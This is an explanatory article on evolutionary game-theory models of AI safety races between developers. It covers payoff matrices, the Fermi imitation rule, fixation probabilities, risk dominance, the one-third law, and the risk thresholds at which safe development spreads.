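# Analytical conditions and simulation in evolutionary models of AI safety races

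## How do evolutionary models describe a safety race?

Evolutionary models of AI safety races are mathematical models in which developers compete to finish a technology first, can go faster by skipping safety precautions, and tend to copy developers who do better. The method comes from evolutionary game theory, which Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, traces to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price worked out mathematical criteria for the outcome of animal contests. Economists, physicists and computer scientists have since used it to study the spread of many kinds of behaviour through a population. Researchers who apply it to AI mostly want to know how large the risk of disaster has to be before careful development becomes common.

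Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recently gave up some speed for safety. In late November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. He considers six weeks a lot because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety progress is not satisfactory by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

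The essay also contains an informal theory of how such choices spread. Amodei grants that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but argues that good practices can spread too, because recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. Both parts of the theory assume that developers adopt what seems to benefit them. The abstract of the 2020 journal article *To Regulate or Not* points out that belief in a race can have the consequences of a race even if there isn't one. Evolutionary models quantify how much developers benefit from a practice and how readily they copy it.

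### The race between two developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019, preprint) describes the race that much of the later work starts from. Two developers work towards a final target that takes W rounds of development at normal speed. In every round, each developer plays either SAFE, following the precautions, or UNSAFE, ignoring them.

SAFE costs c per round and gives a speed of 1. UNSAFE costs nothing and gives a speed s greater than 1, so a developer who always plays it needs only W/s rounds. Each round also brings in a benefit b from intermediate products, which the two developers split in proportion to their speeds. Unsafe play is detected with probability p_fo each round. A detected developer earns nothing from that round, and an undetected rival takes the whole market. The first developer to reach the target wins the prize B, or the two split it equally if they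 arrive together. A developer who has always played UNSAFE suffers a disaster with probability p_r and loses everything it has earned. This risk is proportionally lower for a developer who played UNSAFE only part of the time.

The running example uses the values from one of the preprint's main figures: c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5, W = 100, p_fo = 0.5 and B = 10,000. With these values, a safe developer takes 100 rounds to finish and an unsafe one takes about 67. The table below shows the payoff from a single round to the developer named in the left-hand column, leaving out the prize and the disaster for now.

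| Own move | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | −c + b/2 = 1 | −c + (1 − p_fo)·b/(s+1) + p_fo·b = 1.8 |
| UNSAFE | (1 − p_fo)·s·b/(s+1) = 1.2 | (1 − p_fo²)·b/2 = 1.5 |

Two safe developers each pay 1 and take half of a market worth 4. When a safe developer faces an unsafe one, it takes 1.6 in the half of rounds when the rival goes undetected and all 4 in the other half, which averages 2.8, or 1.8 after the cost of safety. The unsafe rival takes 2.4 when undetected and nothing otherwise, so from this market alone it averages 1.2, less than the safe developer. When both are unsafe, each escapes detection half the time, and then earns 2 if the other also escaped or 4 if it did not. Detection at 50% per round is fairly heavy regulation, and unsafe play is profitable only if the prize outweighs it.

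Han and colleagues measure the success of two fixed strategies, Always Safe (AS) and Always Unsafe (AU), by their average payoff per round over the whole race. Each of the four payoffs has a two-letter name, with S for AS and U for AU. The first letter is the developer's own strategy and the second is its opponent's.

| Own strategy | Rival is AS | Rival is AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS | SS = B/(2W) + 1 = 51 | SU = 1.8 |
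| AU | US = (1 − p_r)(sB/W + 1.2) = 151.2(1 − p_r) | UU = (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + 1.5) = 76.5(1 − p_r) |

Against AS, the unsafe developer wins the whole prize in about 67 rounds, or 150 a round. Two safe developers share the same prize over 100 rounds and get 50 a round each. With p_r at 0.6, an AU developer's payoff is 60.5 against an AS developer (US) and 30.6 against another AU developer (UU). An AS developer would get 51 and 1.8 against the same rivals, so AU does better in both cases. But two AU developers get only 30.6 each, while two AS developers would get 51 each, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma.

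The prize dominates in this example because the race is in what Han and colleagues call the early regime, where the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than the market benefit, b. Here B/W is 100 and b is 4. In the late regime, the target is so distant that B/W has little effect. With W at a million, B/W is 0.01, and payoffs depend almost entirely on b. The preprint fixes W in advance, but Han later restated the race with a random length that averages W rounds.

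Some of these figures depend on modeling choices. Two AU developers win no more prize money between them than two AS developers do. They earn 75 a round rather than 50 only because payoffs count per round and AU finishes sooner, so the model in effect assumes that saving time is valuable in itself. The model also assumes that in a disaster the unsafe developer loses everything and the safe rival loses nothing, whereas many people worry about AI disasters precisely because the harm would spread beyond whoever caused it. Han and colleagues tried a version in which the safe rival also loses some or all of its payoff. This made little difference in the early regime because, as the table shows, a safe developer facing an unsafe one has only 1.8 to lose.

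A more important assumption is that the prize vanishes when an unsafe leader meets with disaster. The safe rival who would have finished second gets none of it, which is why SU contains no p_r. If the survivor inherited the prize instead, SU would rise from 1.8 to 61.8 at p_r = 0.6. UU would also rise, to about 49, since an unsafe survivor could inherit too, but playing safe would now be the better reply to an unsafe rival. Much of the incentive to cut corners in this model therefore comes from the assumption that the runner-up can't win the prize even when the leader meets with disaster.

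### Conditional safety, and what counts as investing in it

Han and colleagues add a third strategy, Conditionally Safe (CS), which plays SAFE in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. This kind of reciprocity is well known to support cooperation in repeated games, because it rewards cooperators and stops rewarding cheats. Two CS developers, or a CS and an AS developer, play SAFE throughout and earn 51 each. A CS developer facing AU is safe for one round and unsafe from then on.

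In the running example, CS's retaliation achieves almost nothing. AU gains a lead in the first round, CS can only match its speed afterwards, and AU takes the whole prize. Against AU, CS averages 1.50 a round, slightly less than the 1.8 that AS gets, while AU earns 151.5(1 − p_r) against CS and 151.2(1 − p_r) against AS. Reciprocity protects cooperators when cheating would forfeit many future rounds of cooperation, but here a one-round lead determines almost all of the payoff.

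The payoff matrix also gives CS a higher payoff than the rules of the race would suggest. A CS developer facing AU is unsafe in all but one of about 67 rounds, so its disaster risk should be about 98.5% of p_r, yet its payoff includes no deduction for disaster. With the deduction, and p_r at 0.6, the payoff would fall from 1.50 to about 0.6. That difference is trivial next to a prize worth 150 a round, but it would matter in the late regime, where all payoffs are about this size.

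CS also requires each developer to see what the other did in the previous round, which can be hard in practice. For example, a commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether outsiders could tell Anthropic's delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which fits an evolutionary model to experimental data, adds a second conditional strategy, Conditionally Antisocial Safe, to AS, AU and CS.

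These models treat safety investment as a yes-or-no choice. In each round, a developer either pays c and moves at speed 1 or pays nothing and moves at speed s. CS can switch between the two over time, but no strategy can take partial precautions, and the models do not distinguish a six-week delay from a six-month one. Models in which safety comes in degrees need a different payoff function and partly different mathematics.

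### How strategies spread

Each race is between two developers from a population of Z developers who can copy one another (Z is 100 in the running example). A developer's success is its average payoff from racing against all the others, so it depends on how common each strategy currently is.

From time to time the process picks two developers at random. One of them looks at the other's success and adopts the other's strategy with probability

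1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)),

where the payoff difference is the other developer's payoff minus its own. This is the Fermi function, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took over from statistical physics for what they named the pairwise comparison process. The selection intensity β sets how strongly success governs copying. At β = 0 the decision is a coin toss. As β grows, developers become ever more certain to copy a more successful rival and ever less likely to copy a less successful one.

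Suppose that 50 of the 100 developers are AS and 50 are AU, with p_r = 0.6 and β = 0.1. The AS developers have an average payoff of 26.2 and the AU developers 45.7. An AS developer that compares itself with an AU developer switches with probability 0.88. An AU developer that compares itself with an AS developer switches with probability 0.12, even though AS has the lower payoff. The effect of β depends on the scale of the payoffs. In the late regime, where payoffs typically differ by about 1, the same β gives a switching probability of only 0.52. Each step is then close to random copying, though the small bias can still add up over many steps.

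Copying alone can never bring back a strategy that has died out. Modellers therefore add mutation: with a small probability μ a developer tries a random strategy instead of copying someone. The name comes from biology, but for companies "experiment" would do as well. Without mutation, a finite population always ends up uniform sooner or later, because chance alone will eventually remove one strategy or the other. When a newcomer's strategy takes over the whole population, it has reached fixation, and the chance of this is its fixation probability. For a single newcomer playing A among Z − 1 developers playing B, the formula is

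ρ = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ Πⱼ exp(−β[P_A(j) − P_B(j)])),

where i runs from 1 to Z − 1 and j from 1 to i, and P_A(j) and P_B(j) are the average payoffs when j developers play A. Each exponential is the chance that the A group shrinks by one divided by the chance that it grows by one. A strategy that starts with a clear advantage makes the first few factors small, and the whole sum stays small with them.

With β = 0, every factor is 1 and ρ is 1/Z, or 1% here. In the running example at p_r = 0.6, one AU newcomer among 99 AS developers takes over with probability 0.64, while one AS newcomer among 99 AU developers does so with probability below 10⁻⁸⁰. We can compare these two probabilities to find which strategy is risk-dominant. The review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) notes that under the Fermi rule this link between fixation and risk dominance holds for any intensity of selection.

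If mutation continues forever, the stationary distribution gives the share of time the population spends in each state over the very long run. With only AS and AU, and mutants so rare that each one takes over or dies out before the next appears, the share of time in the all-AU state is the fixation probability of AU divided by the sum of the two fixation probabilities. In the example, that share is effectively 100%, but it doesn't show how long the population would take to get there.

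### Three ways to study the process

The mean-field description treats the population as infinite and fully mixed. Chance averages out, and what remains is a differential equation for the share x of developers who play AS. Its best-known form is the replicator equation, in which a strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. The Fermi rule leads to a slightly different equation, which Traulsen and colleagues derived by letting the population grow without limit:

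dx/dt = x(1 − x) · tanh[β(P_AS − P_AU)/2].

For small β, the hyperbolic tangent is nearly a straight line, and the equation becomes the replicator equation at a rescaled speed. At larger β the two equations differ, as *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) also reports. With two strategies, they still agree on the direction of change and on where it stops. In the running example at p_r = 0.6, the share of AS falls towards zero from any mixed start under both, but from an even split it initially falls about 29% faster under the rescaled replicator equation than under the Fermi rule.

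A mean-field equation gives the path a population follows from a given starting point. The equation is deterministic, so it does not give a fixation probability. Without a mutation term, a population made up entirely of AS stays that way forever, however well a single AU newcomer would do. Traulsen and colleagues point out that a finite population without mutation must eventually end up with a single strategy, although this may take arbitrarily long. The replicator equation instead predicts lasting coexistence in games where each strategy does better when it is rare.

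The term can be confused with mean-field games, in which each of a very large number of players forecasts how the population will behave and chooses the best plan given that forecast. In equilibrium, the players' plans produce the behavior they forecast. Developers in the evolutionary model only compare their current payoff with one other developer's and may then switch strategies. Both theories replace many separate opponents with an average, but they have little else in common.

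The finite population can also be modelled as a Markov chain, a list of possible states with the probabilities of moving between them. This accounts for chance and gives exact fixation probabilities and stationary distributions, but it requires many states. A hundred developers with three strategies can be arranged in 5,151 ways. Han and colleagues reduce the number of states by assuming the small-mutation limit, in which every mutant takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. Only the three uniform populations then remain as states, and the rate of movement from one to another is the fixation probability divided by the number of alternative strategies. They adopt the limit for computational convenience, but it rules out any long-lived mixture of all three strategies.

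Agent-based simulation replaces the equations with a program that keeps a record of every developer, picks pairs, applies the copying rule, adds mutants, and repeats this many times. It does not require full mixing or rare mutants, and Han recommends it where analytical results are hard to get, such as for populations on complex networks. Its results are estimates. Traulsen and colleagues tested their fixation formula on populations of 20, with 10,000 runs for each point, and found excellent agreement. The same number of runs would estimate the AU newcomer's fixation probability of 0.64 to within about one percentage point. No feasible number of runs would produce a single success for the AS newcomer, so a simulation would give only a count of zero.

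## Where does the risk-dominance condition come from?

Economists developed risk dominance to help predict which equilibrium players will reach in a game that has more than one. The race is such a game when p_r = 0.7, where the payoffs are SS = 51, SU = 1.8, US = 45.4 and UU = 23.0. Each developer does best by matching its rival's choice, so the race has a safe equilibrium and an unsafe one, and developers earn more than twice as much in the safe one.

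John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined risk dominance in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. In a game with two strategies, the risk-dominant one is the better choice for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to play either one. Such a player would expect (51 + 1.8)/2 = 26.4 from AS and (45.4 + 23.0)/2 = 34.2 from AU. Unsafe play is therefore risk-dominant at this level of risk, even though both developers would prefer the safe equilibrium. The main reason is that a safe developer's payoff falls from 51 to 1.8 if its rival plays AU instead of AS.

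This definition concerns the reasoning of a single player. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, connected it to populations. In their model, the more successful strategy always spreads, but rare mutations change some players' strategies. If 100 developers are all AU, again with p_r = 0.7, AS earns more than AU only once at least 80 developers are AS. About 80 would therefore have to mutate at once before the rest copied them. Starting from all AS, about 20 simultaneous mutations to AU are enough. When mutations are very rare, the population therefore spends nearly all its time in the unsafe equilibrium, because it is harder to leave. Peyton Young reached a similar result in the same year.

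The wait for so many simultaneous mutants grows exponentially with the size of the population, as Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008) point out in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations*, use a finite-population model in which selection is random, so a single mutant can take over by luck. They showed that a single player of a strategy like tit-for-tat, on which CS is modelled, can be more likely to take over a population of defectors than it would be by luck alone. The models of AI races use the same approach, and their risk-dominance condition comes from comparing two fixation probabilities.

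### Deriving the condition

Let j be the number of AS developers in a population of Z, with no mutation. Each step changes j by at most one, which makes the process a birth–death chain. Let T⁺(j) be the probability that j rises by one and T⁻(j) the probability that it falls by one. Let x(j) be the probability that AS eventually takes over, starting from j. Then x(0) = 0 and x(Z) = 1, and for every j in between, x(j) equals its own expected value one step later:

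x(j) = T⁺(j)·x(j+1) + T⁻(j)·x(j−1) + [1 − T⁺(j) − T⁻(j)]·x(j).

Rearranging gives

x(j+1) − x(j) = [T⁻(j)/T⁺(j)] · [x(j) − x(j−1)].

Each increment of x is thus the previous increment times a known ratio. The first increment, x(1) − x(0), is the fixation probability of a lone AS developer, ρ_AS. The last one, 1 − x(Z−1), is the chance that AS fails to take over when only one AU developer opposes it, which is the fixation probability of a lone AU developer, ρ_AU. Multiplying all the ratios leads from the first increment to the last, so

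ρ_AU / ρ_AS = Πⱼ T⁻(j)/T⁺(j), for j from 1 to Z − 1.

Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, obtain the same product. Calculating either fixation probability alone requires a sum of many such products, because the increments must add up to 1. The sum is the same for both probabilities, so it cancels in their ratio.

The next step is to insert the Fermi rule. For j to rise, the process must pick an AU developer to reconsider and an AS developer for it to look at. For j to fall, it must pick the same two types in opposite roles, which is equally likely. The picking probabilities cancel, and only the copying probabilities remain. If Δ(j) is the average payoff of AS minus that of AU when j developers are AS, then

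T⁻(j)/T⁺(j) = [1 + exp(−βΔ(j))] / [1 + exp(βΔ(j))] = exp(−βΔ(j)).

A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so ρ_AS/ρ_AU = exp(β Σⱼ Δ(j)). Nobody races against itself. An AS developer therefore has j − 1 AS opponents and Z − j AU opponents, while an AU developer has j AS opponents and Z − j − 1 AU opponents:

Δ(j) = [(j−1)·SS + (Z−j)·SU − j·US − (Z−j−1)·UU] / (Z−1).

As j runs from 1 to Z − 1, the coefficients of SS and UU each add up to (Z−1)(Z−2)/2, and those of SU and US each add up to Z(Z−1)/2. Dividing by Z − 1 gives

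ρ_AS / ρ_AU = exp{(β/2)·[(Z−2)(SS − UU) + Z(SU − US)]}.

A lone AS developer takes over more easily than a lone AU developer when the expression in square brackets is positive, that is, when

(Z−2)·SS + Z·SU > Z·US + (Z−2)·UU.

The selection intensity β multiplies the whole exponent, so it changes the size of the advantage but not which strategy has it. With p_r at 0.6, the square bracket is 98 × 20.4 − 100 × 58.7, or about −3,869. At β = 0.1 the exponent is −193, and a lone AS developer is about 10⁸⁴ times less likely to take over than a lone AU developer. At β = 0.001 it is about seven times less likely.

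In a large population, the difference between Z and Z − 2 hardly matters, and the condition becomes

SS + SU > US + UU.

This is Harsanyi and Selten's comparison with both sides doubled, but the equal weights arise differently here. Their player assigns equal probability to the rival's two moves. In this model, a newcomer's strategy must pass through every mix from one developer using it to all but one, and on average across those mixes, half the developers use it.

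### Small populations

The exact condition can also be written as SS + SU − US − UU > 2(SS − UU)/Z. If two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, the right-hand side is positive, and safe play needs a larger payoff advantage in a small population. At p_r = 0.8, for example, US falls to 30.2 and UU to 15.3. Safe play is then risk-dominant by the large-population formula, since 52.8 exceeds 45.5, but by the exact formula it is risk-dominant only if there are at least 10 developers. With nine or fewer, a lone AU developer is more likely to take over than a lone safe one. Only a few companies compete at the frontier of AI, so the correction could matter if the model's population represents them alone.

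Antal and colleagues trace the correction to the rule that players never play against themselves. The correction disappears if self-play is allowed. In a population of two, each developer's only opponent is the other, and the condition reduces to SU > US. A strategy then only has to earn more than its rival, even if it makes both developers poorer, which biologists call spite. Taylor and colleagues give a game in which strategy A earns 3.1 against A and 1.02 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 1 against B. A earns more than B against either opponent, yet in populations of 21 or fewer the B players have the higher average payoff whatever the mix of strategies, because each B player faces one more A player than each A player does.

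Population size can also reverse the result when neither strategy is always the better reply. In an example from Antal and colleagues, A earns 10 against A and 3 against B, and B earns 11 against A and 1 against B. The exact condition favours B in populations of up to 17 and A in populations of 19 or more, with a tie at 18.

### Copying rules that break the condition

The product became a sum of payoff differences because the Fermi rule contains an exponential. Biologists often use another rule, the frequency-dependent Moran process. In its simplest version, each step selects one developer with probability proportional to its payoff, and a developer drawn at random from the whole population copies its strategy. T⁻(j)/T⁺(j) is then the payoff of AU divided by the payoff of AS. The ratio of the fixation probabilities becomes a product of these payoff ratios, so in a large population the strategy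 with the higher geometric mean payoff across all mixes has the higher fixation probability, whereas risk dominance compares arithmetic means.

*Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation* (Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues, 2006) gives a game in which the arithmetic and geometric means favour different strategies. A earns 16 against A and 8 against B, while B earns 1 against A and 24 against B. The average payoff over all mixes of A and B is 12 for A and 12.5 for B, so B is risk-dominant. An all-B population is also better off than an all-A one. But B does so badly when it is rare that its geometric mean is about 10.1, compared with 11.8 for A. In large populations, the Moran process spends nearly all its time at A.

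In the race itself, changing only how developers imitate each other also reverses which strategy is more likely to take over. At p_r = 0.8, an AS developer's payoff rises from 1.8 among AU developers to 51 among AS developers, while an AU developer's ranges only from 15.3 to 30.2. Over these ranges, the ordinary mean is higher for AS (26.4 against 22.8), but the geometric mean is slightly higher for AU (22.4 against 21.2). With 100 developers and payoffs used directly as fitness, a lone AU developer is more than a thousand times as likely to take over as a lone AS developer. Under the Fermi rule with β = 0.1, the lone AS developer is more likely to take over, by a factor of about 10¹⁴.

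Weak selection removes the disagreement. Fitness is then mostly a constant to which the game adds a little, so the ratio of two fitnesses depends almost entirely on the payoff difference, and the condition holds again. Antal and colleagues note that a version of the Moran process in which fitness is an exponential function of payoff satisfies the condition at every intensity of selection. However, *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that in finite populations, results derived for weak selection do not generally hold when selection is strong.

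### Any mutation rate

Comparing fixation probabilities determines the long-run outcome only in the small-mutation limit, and companies try new policies more often than that limit allows. But for two strategies, Antal and colleagues proved that the same risk-dominance condition determines which strategy is more common on average at any mutation rate and any intensity of selection.

Their proof starts from the borderline case, in which the two sides of the inequality are equal. In every game, Δ(j) + Δ(Z−j) is the same for all j and has the same sign as the square bracket in the formula above. In the borderline case the sum is zero, so the advantage of AS when j developers are AS equals the advantage of AU when j developers are AU. The population is therefore as likely to move up from j as down from Z − j, so it spends equal time at j and at Z − j, and each strategy has an average share of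 one half. Raising SS or SU makes upward moves more likely and downward moves less likely at every j, which increases the average share of AS, while raising US or UU increases that of AU.

The argument requires payoffs from different opponents to add up, so that Δ(j) is a straight line in j. It also requires the payoff difference to be the only thing that distinguishes the strategies, which rules out both biased mutation and the ordinary Moran process under strong selection. In the formulas of Fudenberg and colleagues for rare mutations, trying unsafe play ten times as often as safe play multiplies the ratio of time spent in the all-AU state to time spent in the all-AS state by ten. This matters little against a factor of 10¹⁴, but at p_r = 0.8 and β = 0.001 the advantage of AS in fixation probability is only about 1.4 to 1, and a modest bias towards trying unsafe play would cancel it.

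The theorem predicts which strategy is more common, but not by how much. At p_r = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the share of AS is effectively zero when mutations are rare. If half of all updates were random experiments, an infinite population would settle at about 32% AS. AU is in the majority in both cases, as the theorem predicts.

### Beating the rival, beating chance and resisting invasion

"Selection favours safety" can have several meanings, and the conditions for them differ. Besides comparing AS with AU, modellers often compare AS with the 1/Z chance of a neutral newcomer, one whose strategy makes no difference to its payoff. To find when AS does better than that under weak selection, one can expand the fixation formula for small β:

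ρ_AS ≈ 1/Z + (β/Z²) Σⱼ (Z−j)·Δ(j).

The factor Z − j gives more weight to mixes in which AS is still rare, because a lone newcomer starts there and often gets no further. In a large population, the average AS share under these weights is one third. Because Δ(j) is a straight line, its weighted average is its value at that share. A lone AS developer's chance of taking over the population therefore exceeds 1/Z if AS earns more than AU when a third of the population is AS, which gives the condition SS + 2SU > US + 2UU. Nowak and colleagues introduced this one-third law in 2004. For a population of any size, the condition is (Z−2)SS + (2Z−1)SU > (Z+1)US + (2Z−4)UU.

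Resistance to invasion depends only on how a newcomer does at first. An all-AS population resists AU if a lone AU developer earns less than the AS developers around it. In a large population that means SS > US, and an all-AU population likewise resists AS if UU > SU. The table shows the results of all these tests for the race at p_r = 0.8.

| Test | Condition for large Z | AS share at which payoffs are compared | AS payoff minus AU payoff |
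|---|---|---|---|
| AS takes over more easily than AU | SS + SU > US + UU | one half | 3.6 |
| AS takes over more easily than a neutral newcomer (weak selection) | SS + 2SU > US + 2UU | one third | −2.1 |
| An all-AS population resists AU | SS > US | almost all | 20.8 |
| An all-AU population resists AS | UU > SU | almost none | −13.5 |

Safe play is risk-dominant here, but it fails the one-third law. With 100 developers and β = 0.001, a lone AS developer takes over with a probability of about 0.88% and a lone AU developer with about 0.63%, compared with 1% for a neutral newcomer. Selection therefore works against change in both directions, though less against a change to safety. Under stronger selection (β = 0.1), the probabilities fall to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ for AS and 5 × 10⁻²⁸ for AU. AS is still favoured, but a population that started out unsafe would stay unsafe for an extremely long time.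 Antal and colleagues give the same warning about strong selection for all games with two stable equilibria, like the all-safe and all-unsafe populations here.

A strategy can resist invasion and still be replaced by a single newcomer more often than chance would predict. Taylor and colleagues describe a game in which A earns 2.9 against A and 1.8 against B, while B earns 2.2 against A and 2 against B. In populations of four or more, a lone A starts at a disadvantage, yet in populations of 10 to 76 it takes over more often than a neutral newcomer would. Its disadvantage is small and turns into an advantage once A's share passes about two ninths. In larger populations, A has to survive many more unfavourable steps to reach that share, and its chance of taking over falls below the neutral 1/Z again. Taylor and colleagues combine the tests for invasion and takeover in both directions and find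 eight possible patterns. An infinite population has only four: A wins outright, B wins outright, the two coexist, or each resists invasion by the other.

### Weak selection first, or a large population first

The one-third law assumes both weak selection and a large population, and whether it holds depends on which limit is taken first. *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (Sample and Allen, 2016) works out both orders for the Moran process. If β first becomes tiny and the population then grows, the one-third law holds. If the population first becomes huge and selection then weakens, a lone AS developer's probability of taking over exceeds 1/Z only if SU > UU and AS is at least as good as AU by the risk-dominance comparison, apart from borderline cases. In a large population, the newcomer must earn more than the AU developers from the start, because selection has time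 to eliminate it before its strategy becomes common.

The race at p_r = 0.9 shows the difference under the Fermi rule. UU is then 7.7, still well above SU at 1.8, so a lone AS developer starts at a disadvantage, but the one-third law is still satisfied, by 54.6 to 30.4. With 100 developers and β = 0.001, the AS newcomer has a 1.35% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a neutral newcomer. With β = 0.1, its chance falls to 0.09%. Raising the population to 10,000 while keeping β at 0.001 has a similar effect, giving the AS newcomer a chance of about 0.0014%, compared with 0.01% for a neutral one. The result depends roughly on the product of β and the population size Z, so a small β or a large Z alone doesn't show which version applies. *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (2018) also notes that the weaker the selection, the larger the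 population must be before the large-population behaviour appears.

The comparison between AS and AU does not have this problem. Sample and Allen found that SS + SU > US + UU is the condition for ρ_AS > ρ_AU in both orders, apart from ties. Under the Fermi rule, the exact formula shows this because β cannot change the sign of the exponent. But β can change the result of the comparison with 1/Z, so a paper that reports safety as "favoured" needs to specify which comparison it used.

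### Races with more than two developers

The derivation extends to races among N developers whom the process draws at random from the population of Z. Let S(k) be the payoff to an AS developer in a race where k of the N developers are AS, counting itself, and U(k) the payoff to an AU developer in such a race. The birth–death chain and the Fermi rule are unchanged, so ρ_AS/ρ_AU is still exp(β Σⱼ Δ(j)). Only the average payoffs are new. An AS developer's average weights each S(k) by the chance of drawing k − 1 AS developers and N − k AU developers as its opponents:

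P_AS(j) = Σₖ S(k) · C(j−1, k−1) · C(Z−j, N−k) / C(Z−1, N−1), for k from 1 to N.

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. For an AU developer, the corresponding average is

P_AU(j) = Σₖ U(k) · C(j, k) · C(Z−j−1, N−1−k) / C(Z−1, N−1), for k from 0 to N − 1.

Adding up over all j simplifies these weights considerably. Every S(k) and U(k) ends up with the same weight, Z/N, except for the two payoffs from uniform groups, S(N) and U(0), whose weight is Z/N − 1. Selection therefore favours AS when

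S(1) + … + S(N) − [U(0) + … + U(N−1)] > (N/Z)·[S(N) − U(0)].

With N = 2, this is the earlier exact condition. As Z grows, the right-hand side approaches zero, and the condition becomes that AS must earn more than AU in total when every group composition counts equally.

The compositions added by a third developer can change which strategy is risk-dominant. Suppose p_r = 0.8, only the prize counts, and tied winners share it equally. With two developers, AS collects 50 from the all-safe race, the only composition in which it wins anything, and AU collects 30 + 15 = 45 over its two compositions, so AS is risk-dominant. With three developers, AS collects only 33.3 from the all-safe race, while AU collects 30 + 15 + 10 = 55, so AS is no longer risk-dominant at the same disaster risk.

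Some of the guarantees also fail in larger races. With N above 2, Δ(j) is usually a curve instead of a straight line, so the theorem about arbitrary mutation rates no longer applies, and the payoffs at a one-third share no longer determine whether a newcomer's fixation probability exceeds 1/Z. The ratio of fixation probabilities remains exact under the Fermi rule, but it determines the long-run shares only when mutations are rare. Infinite-population reasoning also becomes less reliable. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* shows that in games with many players, selection can oppose a mutant's invasion without opposing its takeover, however large the population, and that there is no rule of thumb for how large a population must be before an infinite-population model approximates it well.

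## What thresholds does the condition give for a safety race?

In the early regime, the prize is so large that the market benefit and the cost of safety hardly affect the result. If we ignore both and take B/(2W), which each of two safe developers earns per round, as the unit of payoff, then

SS = 1, SU = 0, US = 2s(1 − p_r) and UU = s(1 − p_r).

The factor of 2 in US is there because an unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize instead of half. The risk-dominance condition, SS + SU > US + UU, becomes 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or

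p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.78, so safe play becomes risk-dominant only when an unsafe developer would lose everything in more than 78% of its races. The same substitution gives the thresholds for the other tests.

| Test | Condition for large Z | Threshold on p_r, prize only | At s = 1.5 | With the full payoffs of the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-safe earns more than all-unsafe | SS > UU | 1 − 1/s | 0.333 | 0.333 |
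| All-safe resists a lone unsafe developer | SS > US | 1 − 1/(2s) | 0.667 | 0.663 |
| Safe play is risk-dominant | SS + SU > US + UU | 1 − 1/(3s) | 0.778 | 0.768 |
| Safe play passes the one-third law | SS + 2SU > US + 2UU | 1 − 1/(4s) | 0.833 | 0.821 |

An all-unsafe population resists a lone safe developer at risk levels up to p_r = 1 if only the prize counts, and up to p_r = 0.98 with the full payoffs. Under weak selection, the one-third threshold does not depend on the Fermi rule. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) describes proofs of the one-third law for a very large class of random processes that population geneticists study.

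### Compliance, dilemma and innovation

Han and colleagues use two of these thresholds to divide early races into three zones. The innovation zone lies below 1 − 1/s, where unsafe development gives everyone a higher payoff and also spreads. The compliance zone lies above 1 − 1/(3s), where safe development gives the higher payoff and spreads. The dilemma zone lies between them, from 0.33 to 0.78 in the example. There, all developers would have higher payoffs if all were safe, but copying leads them to unsafe play. Han and colleagues recommend regulating unsafe play only in the dilemma zone, because a rule would change nothing in the compliance zone and would lose the gains from speed in the innovation zone.

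The dilemma zone contains two games. When p_r is between 0.33 and 0.67, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the earlier example at p_r = 0.6. In that range, a regulator would have to keep its rule permanently, because the first developer to cut corners after the rule lapsed would earn more than all the others.

When p_r is between 0.67 and 0.78, the race has both a safe and an unsafe equilibrium, as in the earlier example at p_r = 0.7. Safety therefore sustains itself once it is common, so a temporary rule could be enough if it lasted until nearly everyone was safe. A temporary rule could also help in the compliance zone, where a population that starts out unsafe can stay unsafe for a very long time.

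Han and colleagues also conclude that controlling the speed of AI teams is essential in the early regime. Their formulas only partly support this. The dilemma zone has a width of 2/(3s), so it grows as the speed advantage shrinks. At s = 1.1, it runs from 0.09 to 0.70. Slowing unsafe play lowers the level of risk needed to establish safety, but it causes a larger drop in the level at which developers are better off safe. Because the winner takes the whole prize, a developer who is 1% faster wins as surely as one who is 50% faster, and only removing the advantage completely would change that.

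The lower boundary of the dilemma zone depends on what counts as social welfare. Han and colleagues use the developers' average payoff, which leaves out everyone else, including users. Suppose each disaster also harmed outsiders as much as it harmed the developer. All-safe would then be better for society above p_r = 0.17 instead of 0.33. The upper boundary would stay at 0.78 because the developers' own payoffs would not change, so the dilemma zone would be wider.

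Both boundaries assume that the prize is lost if the leader has a disaster. If a surviving rival inherited it instead, SU would rise from 0 to 2p_r and UU from s(1 − p_r) to s(1 − p_r²). With s = 1.5, all-safe would then beat all-unsafe when p_r is above 0.58, and safe play would be risk-dominant above 0.59, so the dilemma zone would almost disappear. Some developers would still take risks, because a lone unsafe developer among safe ones would still gain by being unsafe until p_r reached 0.67, as before.

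### How far the short formula can be trusted

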